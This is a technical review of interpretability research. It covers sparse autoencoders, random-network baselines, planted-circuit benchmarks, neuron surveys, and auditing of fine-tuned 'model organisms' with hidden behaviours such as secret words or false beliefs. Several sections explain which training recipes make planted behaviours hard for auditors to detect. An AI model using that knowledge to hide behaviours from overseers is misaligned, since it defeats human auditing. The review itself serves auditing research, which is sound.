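Fully trained SAEs usually score higher than the random baselines, but the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if the tests depended on finding real features. Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. They cite 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but these figures come from different baselines, and the frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on probing scored only 0.55 on editing. They also compared each baseline with a fully trained SAE across two types of SAE and three layers in two models, with three random seeds each. The fully trained SAE was significantly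 better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing.

The softest baseline is also less random than it sounds. It requires each direction to keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, but the direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a perpendicular direction learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that there is practically no chance that any entry could reach the exact direction of a real feature, but a partial match may be enough for these tests. They also tried stricter limits. With a required similarity of 0.95, the editing score was still 0.68, though even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a learned direction.

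Interpretability scores raise a similar problem. The least constrained baseline scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90, but the judge scores an entry only by which texts activate it. That depends on the encoder, which was free to learn in this baseline. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, and only about 30 per cent of entries then scored above 0.7.

This is still more than one might expect from random weights. The size of the dictionary probably helps explain the probing result too. If each of its 73,728 entries had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a given concept by luck, about seven would match, and the probing test picks the best one. The dead salmon's brain appeared to have active spots for the same reason, since testing many locations made some chance matches likely.

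Good reconstruction is no better evidence that an SAE has found real features. On artificial data built from 3,200 known features, three of the four types of SAE tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Small differences between scores may mean little. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variance in automated interpretability scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the metrics in SAEBench and advised against using two of them at all. Korznikov and colleagues used SAEBench for probing and editing, but did not use those two metrics.

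### The same model with a different seed

If an SAE finds the features a model uses, retraining it from a different random start should give roughly the same dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed for their initial weights.

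The entries of an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, and ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

SAEs with 32,768 entries trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their entries, while SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Training more SAEs on the Pythia layer only slowly reduced the proportion of unmatched entries. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

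Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Entries that recurred in more SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but an auditor who trained a single SAE would still miss some interpretable features. Failing to find an entry for deception, for example, would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

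Agreement depends heavily on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs. SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on total activation agreed more often, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent overlap with smaller dictionaries of that kind. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The 30 per cent figure therefore describes one method applied to one layer at one dictionary size, rather than a property of Llama 3 8B.

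Low overlap between seeds is evidence against the idea that a single SAE lists the features "truly used" by the model, and Paulo and Belrose suggest treating its dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations. Low overlap doesn't show that the features are false. A map of a country by language and a map by climate could both be accurate and still share few borders. Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, since two SAEs trained on the same random network might both find a feature for the word "record".

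### Explanations as estimates

Meloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which can be uncertain or wrong in the way a poll can. A researcher would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which candidate explanations are in the running, and how to measure error. For a circuit, one question might be what the model outputs when a certain head is set to its average. If $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts for question $q$, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer and $D$ measures the difference, the best explanation is the one with the lowest average error:

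$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\,D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\,\big]$$

Several explanations may have equally low error, as the XOR circuits did, and Meloux and colleagues would then report the whole group. Researchers can shrink the group by asking more questions, especially about interventions, or by restricting which explanations they consider, though they should report that restriction as an assumption. Dropping difficult questions doesn't shrink the group, because an explanation that is correct on every question is also correct on any subset of them.

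The proposal also includes a test against random networks. The researcher applies the method to the trained network and gets a score $T_{\mathrm{obs}}$, then applies it to $B$ null models and counts how many do at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,T_{\mathrm{null}} \ge T_{\mathrm{obs}}\,\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

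Meloux and colleagues first compared trained and random networks using BERT, an older language model, with linear probes that predicted whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent vector. The researchers averaged these vectors over the text, so the probe in effect received a list of the review's words, and words like "terrible" reveal the sentiment.

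A second test used probes to label each word's part of speech. Only probes on the middle layers were more accurate than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already available from the words themselves. The comparison with random copies separates that part from what the trained layers add.

The third test gave a positive result. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Other researchers had used this experiment as evidence that language models contain a model of the world. In this test, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones and were clearly ahead by the end. The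 trained layers therefore contribute something, but comparing the probe only with guessing would greatly overstate how much.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) similarly treats explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function. Meloux and colleagues consider this view compatible with their own approach for describing how a network behaves on ordinary inputs, but insufficient for claims such as "this component implements this step", which need evidence from interventions.

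They also argue that the tests need not take much compute. This is true for probes but doubtful for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. Heap and colleagues report about 70 hours on one high-end GPU for each version of the largest Pythia model, so twenty random versions would take about 1,400 hours. With just one random network of a given kind, the lowest possible $p$ is one half, so most published comparisons of this type can show that trained and random networks look alike but can't give a meaningful $p$-value for a difference.

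### Which random network?

"Random" can mean several things, and each version leaves different properties of the trained network in place.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from before training | Architecture | Training matters, perhaps only through the size of the activations |
| Random weights with the trained mean and variance | Architecture and rough scale of each matrix | The arrangement of the weights, or their extreme values, matters |
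| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | Architecture and the exact set of values | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Architecture and information about single tokens | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| Trained activations, randomly rotated | Everything a linear probe can read | Individual coordinates matter |
| Trained network with shuffled labels | The whole network | The activations are related to the labels |

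Weights from before training, which seem the most natural choice for comparison, can differ from trained weights in size as well as in structure. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs fitted to an untrained network looked less like the trained model's SAEs than did SAEs fitted to a random network whose weights matched the trained model's in scale. They suspect that the scale of the untrained weights explains this. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the untrained network might attribute such a difference to learned features.

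Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights still contains few extreme values, while trained matrices may have some very large weights. Shuffling the trained weights keeps these large values but moves them to random positions, which also disrupts any unusually large coordinates in the residual stream. To test whether outliers explain a result, a researcher would need a comparison that leaves them in place.

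Keeping the trained embeddings is a stricter test of what the layers contribute, and the place-name experiment shows how much difference it can make. But such a network has still learned something. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas studied transformers in which only the embeddings are trained and every other weight stays random. These models acquire abilities that Heap and colleagues describe as surprising. The embeddings in Heap and colleagues' own random models were trained to work with different layers, but the random layers may still take part in a real computation.

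The right comparison also depends on the method. Randomly rotating the residual stream takes little compute and works for testing claims about single coordinates, because it destroys whatever was special about them. A linear probe would score the same after the rotation, so this comparison is useless for linear probes.

### After the comparison

Meloux and colleagues call correcting these artifacts "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, and beating the random one shows only that at least one of those differences affects the score. The XOR circuits fit the network's behaviour equally well, so a test based on that measure would give them all the same result and couldn't identify the right one.

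Failing the comparison also supports only limited conclusions. A method can fail because its results are artifacts, as with guided backpropagation, or because the random network also has the property, as with the direction for "record". The film-review probes failed, but the later layers may still have learned something about sentiment that a harder task might reveal.

To support a particular explanation, researchers need to test it against specific rivals. For example, Pythia might represent only which country a place is in, not its coordinates. The place-name probe could still predict latitude and longitude fairly well by placing every French town near the middle of France, and it could easily outperform a probe trained on a network with random layers. Researchers could detect this by checking whether the probe can tell Lille from Marseille, but not by adding more random networks. If the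 probe can tell them apart, researchers would still have to change the part of the activation it reads and see whether the model's answers about distance or direction change too.

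## Testing methods on models with a known answer

A null model can expose a result as an artifact, but it can't show that an explanation of a trained network is correct. To check that, researchers need a network whose computation or behaviour they already know, so they build or train one and test whether the method finds the known answer. How they build or train it can make that answer much easier or harder to find than anything a network learns in ordinary training.

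### Compiled programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The compiler turns instructions that work on each position separately into MLPs, and instructions that move information between positions into attention heads.

Their main example computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP first marks each "x" as 1 and every other token as 0, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the averages. A method that explains the network correctly should recover both steps.

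Compiled models are an unusually easy test. The compiler reserves separate, perpendicular directions for every variable throughout the network and leaves out normalisation layers. Most of the weights are exactly zero, and no features are in superposition. Reading single residual-stream coordinates would work very well on such a model, but the rotation argument gives no reason to expect the same of a trained transformer.

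To make compiled models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept the other weights fixed. The network that counts x's still worked when compressed to six dimensions. A network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It seems to have encoded the target position as a single number instead of using a separate coordinate for each position. The compressed network was therefore more like a trained one, but its designers no longer knew exactly how it worked. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

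In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary weights to follow a known circuit. They matched each part of a compiled model to a part of a new transformer. During training, they patched matching parts of both models with activations from another input and penalised any difference between the two models' outputs.

An earlier version of this training patched only the matched parts, so unmatched parts could still affect the output. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2, and the matched part does so while one unmatched part adds x and another subtracts it. The output is always right, even when a researcher patches the matched part, but patching either unmatched part changes it. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also patching unmatched parts during training and penalising any effect on the output. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs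 and one on a simplified version of GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing the sentence about Mary and John.

The new weights are distributed much more like ordinary trained weights, and the circuits seem harder to find than in compiled models. On this collection, ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. The two methods had looked about equally good on a few earlier tasks. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time.

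That ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. The planted models had very small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they passed every patching test, and this may have put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. One gradient method, which averages over several steps between two inputs, still did about as well as ACDC. The researchers describe the collection as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it won't be faithful on a large language model. That claim seems too strong if the training method causes some of the failures. The models are also tiny and have one circuit each, so the researchers didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders.

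### Features that take up little room

A planted computation can also be hard to find because the network represents it weakly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several unrelated features of each input separately. In the simplest experiment, an MLP received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network computed both perfectly, even on new inputs, so both mattered equally to its behaviour.

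The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explains. If $\phi(x)$ is the activation with its average subtracted, $f(x)$ the feature's value (also centred) and $W$ the best linear prediction of one from the other, the share is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x) - W f(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}$$

The follow-up paper *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports this share as over 50 per cent for the easy feature and around 5 per cent for the hard one.

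An easy feature can account for most of the variance even when the network computes both features perfectly. Suppose the easy feature sets one coordinate to 3 or −3 and the hard feature sets another to 1 or −1. The easy feature has 90 per cent of the variance, but the next layer can read both without error from the sign of each coordinate. Flipping the hard feature's label also takes a smaller change to the activations. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this in the trained network, where they could flip either label without affecting the other and the hard one took a smaller change.

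Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it but didn't close it. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute the hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking "either but not both", or by checking the two possible cases separately. Each method leaves a different pattern in the activations. When the researchers counted all these patterns and also trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10 per cent of examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

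The network's design can change the bias or reverse it. Moderate dropout with Adam led to a slight bias toward the hard feature by the end of training, while dropout with SGD left the easy one dominant. Among image networks that reported an object's colour, texture and shape, those without residual connections represented colour most strongly. ResNets, which have residual connections, represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first. When the picture contained three objects and there were fewer possible answers, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Correcting for the bias with a fixed rule, such as "hard features are ten times weaker", would therefore be unwise.

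The bias can badly distort the results of representational similarity analysis, which compares two networks without matching their neurons. For each network, a researcher lists the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists. In the small example, two inputs that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart and two that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart, so the easy feature largely determines the list. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained only on easy tasks. Using cosine distance instead didn't fix this.

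Sparse autoencoders may have the same problem, because their training rewards them for reconstructing whatever varies most. Lampinen and colleagues make this argument without testing it, but the arithmetic supports it. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $a$ when it is present, and the dictionary has an entry in exactly the right direction with strength $z$. If the penalty on total strength has weight $\lambda$, training minimises

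$$(a-z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 2.4$, a feature of length 3 gets a strength of 1.8 and a feature of length 1 gets none, even though the SAE has an entry that matches it exactly. An SAE for the MLP above could leave out the hard feature and still explain about 95 per cent of the variance. TopK SAEs don't use this penalty, but they keep only a few entries, and minimising reconstruction error favours those for large features.

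Causal tests only partly help. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually intervene on features found with tools that favour high variance. An intervention can confirm that such a feature matters, but not that the tools missed no other important features. They recommend characterising a system's whole behaviour first, so that any unexplained behaviour reveals a missing feature. This is easy for a model with two outputs but very hard for a language model. That difficulty is a problem for auditors, because the experiments suggest that a network would weakly represent a harmful behaviour that is rare in training and complicated to compute.

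### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Safety researchers more often train a known behaviour into a model than build in a known computation. They fine-tune a language model to have an odd habit or false belief, then test whether an auditing method can discover it. A model altered in this way is called a model organism. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the usual way of fine-tuning these models can make the habit or belief far too easy to discover.

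They studied 33 model organisms built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some gave harmful advice, some hid a secret word in a guessing game, and one had come to love cats after training on nothing but number sequences. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

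$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{\mathrm{tuned}} - h_j^{\mathrm{original}}\big]$$

These texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, but the difference still revealed it. One way to read the vector is to insert it into a prompt for repeating a token and see which tokens the model predicts. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Adding the vector during generation also revealed the topic. For example, the cat-loving model began to write about a "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

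An AI agent with these readouts and five chances to question the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by always favouring cakes slightly. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that replacing them along almost any direction did some damage.

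Adding ordinary web text to the training data weakened the traces. One part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened them considerably, and with equal parts the agent no longer identified the topic on average. However, the added text also made Llama 3.2 1B learn the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. A method that succeeds on a narrowly trained model organism may therefore be detecting how repetitive its training data was, and an auditor shouldn't expect the same success on a behaviour that arose in broad training.

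### The same behaviour, trained seven ways

If the training recipe matters this much, a fair test has to vary the recipe while keeping the behaviour fixed. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) with three harmless behaviours. One set of models treated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, another favoured Italian food, and the third brought up submarines whenever the topic was military.

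Six of the seven training methods modified a finished model. The researchers used example conversations, documents that indirectly convey the behaviour, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. They tried each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, was meant to be more realistic. It repeated the model's original preference training with less than 2.5 per cent of the data changed to favour the behaviour.

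With two base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, this makes 42 combinations. The total rises to 61 with reruns of the OLMo cake models with the training data in two other orders, and submarine models trained on newly generated data. The researchers also trained 96 "students" by distillation, which means fine-tuning a clean model on the answers of a teacher model that already shows the behaviour. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because models with the same base can pass on traits through data that looks unrelated.

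A strong habit could be easier to detect than a weak one, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions showed the behaviour about equally often when prompted on the topic. In the OLMo models with integrated training, the rate was 31 per cent for the cake facts, 12 per cent for Italian food and 81 per cent for submarines. Nearly all the other trained versions were within six percentage points of the integrated one. The researchers left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results because some of them revealed the behaviour in ordinary conversation.

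They tested four methods on the difference between a model and its ancestor: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, steering with the average difference, and activation oracles. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The results varied widely. The table gives the logit lens scores for the OLMo submarine models. Each score is the average total probability on tokens relevant to the behaviour.

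| Training method | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO afterwards, mixed with unrelated data | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Example conversations, mixed | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Example conversations, unmixed | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the most readable version scores about 20 times as high as the least readable. One layer earlier, that most readable version has the lowest score. A benchmark with a single model and a single layer could therefore make the logit lens look excellent or useless, depending on which model and layer it used.

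Models trained with integrated DPO were usually the hardest or second hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, for all three behaviours and both base models. Distillation hid the behaviour about as well. The next table gives the average share of judgements that identified the right behaviour using activation oracles.

| Models | Correct |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
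| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained models | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are harder to read because they learn from a teacher's ordinary answers, which lack the unnatural style of the original training data. The integrated models may be harder to read partly because they started from a checkpoint before preference training, so comparing them with that checkpoint also picks up everything else they learned from hundreds of thousands of answer pairs. This can't explain why the students are harder to read, because they started as finished models.

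Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the two studies treated behaviour strength differently. Minder and colleagues kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed as they added web text, which in Llama weakened the planted belief as well as its trace. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong, and the mixed version of their DPO cake model saw about 13,500 examples, compared with 2,700 for the unmixed one. The extra training could restore the trace along with the behaviour. But the belief weakened much less in Minder and colleagues' other two models, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

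Changing only the source of the training data also changed the scores, and switching the base model sometimes changed which training recipes were easiest to read. The order of the training data had little effect, but the researchers checked this only for the cake facts, which were hard to detect anyway.

The methods also depended heavily on having an earlier version of the model to compare with. For the submarine model that scored 0.687, the logit lens scored about 0.00001 when applied to the model alone. Outside auditors often have no suitable earlier version of a commercial model. SAEs did poorly even with the comparison. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the level expected from noise. That test used one ready-made dictionary at one layer, so it is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

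The models had only about a billion parameters, and a larger model could store a complicated behaviour differently. A fondness for submarines is also a poor stand-in for deception. Integrated training covered only the preference stage. The researchers expect behaviours learned earlier to be even harder to detect, but they didn't test this. The results are strong evidence that a method's score on one recipe doesn't predict its score on another, but much weaker evidence about which recipe best resembles a behaviour that nobody planted. The researchers recommend that benchmarks include several recipes, including distillation, and report how strongly each model shows the behaviour.

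### Small networks that resist explanation

Finding a planted behaviour is much easier than explaining everything a network does. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, released to test whether a network can be explained completely. They were trained in the ordinary way, so their designers know the task and every weight but not the algorithm each network learned. The best-studied ones read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest number.

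With no planted algorithm to check against, Hilton and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center judge an explanation by whether it can predict the network's accuracy. The prediction has to follow from the weights, without running the network on examples and counting its mistakes. It competes with exactly that kind of counting. If the true accuracy is $p$, an estimate from $n$ random examples has an average squared error of

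$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, testing it on 10,000 examples typically gives an estimate of its accuracy within about 0.2 percentage points. A good explanation of the network should give an estimate at least as close with the same amount of computation. This is a demanding standard, because a plausible account of what each neuron does cannot meet it without leading to an accurate estimate.

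The researchers easily met this standard for a network with 10 parameters and two inputs. Its output consists of flat pieces joined at straight boundaries, so they could directly calculate where it goes wrong, which happens in about one in 13,000 cases. For a network with 32 parameters and three inputs, they used approximate symmetries in the weights to roughly match random sampling. They consider this network more or less fully understood.

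They did not succeed with a network of 432 parameters, which has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers. They found some interpretable parts, including a neuron that approximately computes the largest number so far with one position left out, minus the most recent number. Such maxima are useful for the task. For the sequence 5, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number, while leaving out either of the others gives 9. The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand, with 22 neurons, that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they couldn't turn their understanding of the trained network into a competitive estimate of its 95.3 per cent accuracy. Checking every flat piece is also impractical, because the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

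In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still said such networks could be "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". He proposed matching random sampling as a practical target on the way to a complete explanation.

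## What surveys of released models show

Even a network with 432 parameters can be too hard to explain completely, so nobody is close to explaining all of a model with billions. Surveys of released models have the easier goal of measuring how many neurons researchers can describe, or checking whether a tool that works on one model also works on another, without retraining anything. In late 2026 several surveys concluded that neurons in language models are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. Critics soon replied, partly because the models' design may have produced some of the result.

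### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

Cammarata recalls that few neurons seemed interpretable in 2023. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. His October 2026 essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in which roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

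A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a gated neuron has two. Counting poles separately is reasonable because a negative activation reverses the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, but separate counting also raises the score. A neuron that responds to chess when positive and to rivers when negative has two clean poles, but someone counting neurons would call it polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in only 81 per cent of neurons.

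The models, the tools, the judges and the unit of counting all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't show that newer models are cleaner. Running the 2026 tools on the 2023 models would separate the effect of better tools from the effect of changes in the models.

Two of Cammarata's examples show how much the figure depends on whether a researcher counts weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations occur where the next word is "boat", which his tool missed because it used only the text before each activation. In the sets he examined more closely, he puts the share of strong activations that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent, though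 these samples were small.

Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, states the estimate more firmly than Cammarata did. Africa summarises the last group as the 2 to 4 per cent that "looked like arbitrary mixtures", while Cammarata wrote only that nobody understands them yet. Africa adds, however, that the most optimistic reading of the essay is highly speculative.

### Pruning, detecting and simulating

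The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and tests three ways in which neurons could have failed as a unit of study. A neuron might have no identifiable role on its own, it might respond to too many different things, or it might be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict its behavior.

The pruning test concerns the first possibility. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in each layer's chosen experts to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.058 would mean this probability typically falls by about 6 per cent. The increase is modest given that most of the activity was removed, but it isn't negligible, since training GPT-2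 Small to work without LayerNorm raised its loss by 2.2 per cent.

An average over ordinary text can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe using double-negative activations, in which a neuron's gate and value are both negative, to restore reasoning. These activations are small, so a rule that keeps only the largest activations tends to discard them. The same rule would discard the most recognisable activity of OLMo's "again" neuron.

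To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron's main mode is about Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Grouping by circuit is better than grouping by topic because a neuron may play the same role in two passages that look unrelated. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

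AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is easy to rule out, because a judge given the description "responds to Colorado" can reject a recipe or a football report whether or not the neuron also responds to Utah.

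The same accuracy is less useful to an auditor when a neuron rarely fires strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both on those passages and on the rest. The judge will find 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 4,995 others, so the neuron fires strongly on fewer than one in fifty of the flagged passages.

In the simulation test, a model used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers compared the damage from ablating the neuron with the damage that remained when the guesses replaced the real activations. If $L$ is the loss in each condition, the score is

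$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{ablated}} - L_{\mathrm{simulated}}}{L_{\mathrm{ablated}} - L_{\mathrm{ceiling}}}$$

where the ceiling marks the most damage that a simulation could restore. The score was 73 per cent in the range where the neurons fire strongly. Suppose ablation raises the loss on some passages from 2.000 to 2.010 and the ceiling is 2.002. Recovering 73 per cent of the restorable 0.008 brings the loss down to about 2.004, which undoes 58 per cent of the full damage. This is a harder test than detection because it requires the right strength at the right token, and because it measures the effect on the model instead of a judge's opinion.

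The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. They probably could not have done this if the descriptions were too vague to identify what drives a neuron. But all of these results are best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and that descriptions capture stronger activations more precisely. The combined effect of the weaker activations remains mostly undescribed.

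### What a neuron writes

A neuron can fire on many unrelated inputs and still do only one thing, because its output vector is fixed and the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of it. Shone and Dunlap therefore judge neurons by their contribution to the model's output as well as by what makes them fire. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel looks quite coherent when judged by its output, even though its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture.

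They read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This percentage can't be compared with Cammarata's because it counts cases instead of neurons or poles. A neuron that contributed one concept in chess games and an unrelated one in recipes would not be counted. The result still bears on superposition, because if neurons routinely stored unrelated features together, they would probably write the wrong concept along with the right one more often.

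Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which earlier researchers had treated as a reason to give up on single neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and built a gradient-based method for tracing circuits made of these neurons. As J Bostock remarks in a reply to Africa, using neurons would let researchers trace circuits in the raw network without first training transcoders, which replace the MLPs with learned dictionaries.

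In Shone and Dunlap's safety tests, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. An auditor with good labelled examples would probably still want a classifier, but neurons are more useful when nobody yet knows what to label.

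### A smaller share, but more neurons

Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same kind of pruning to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense (every neuron computes on every token) and six were mixtures of experts. inneratom-ai limited the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

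In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The last column below shows each family's average rise per doubling of parameter count.

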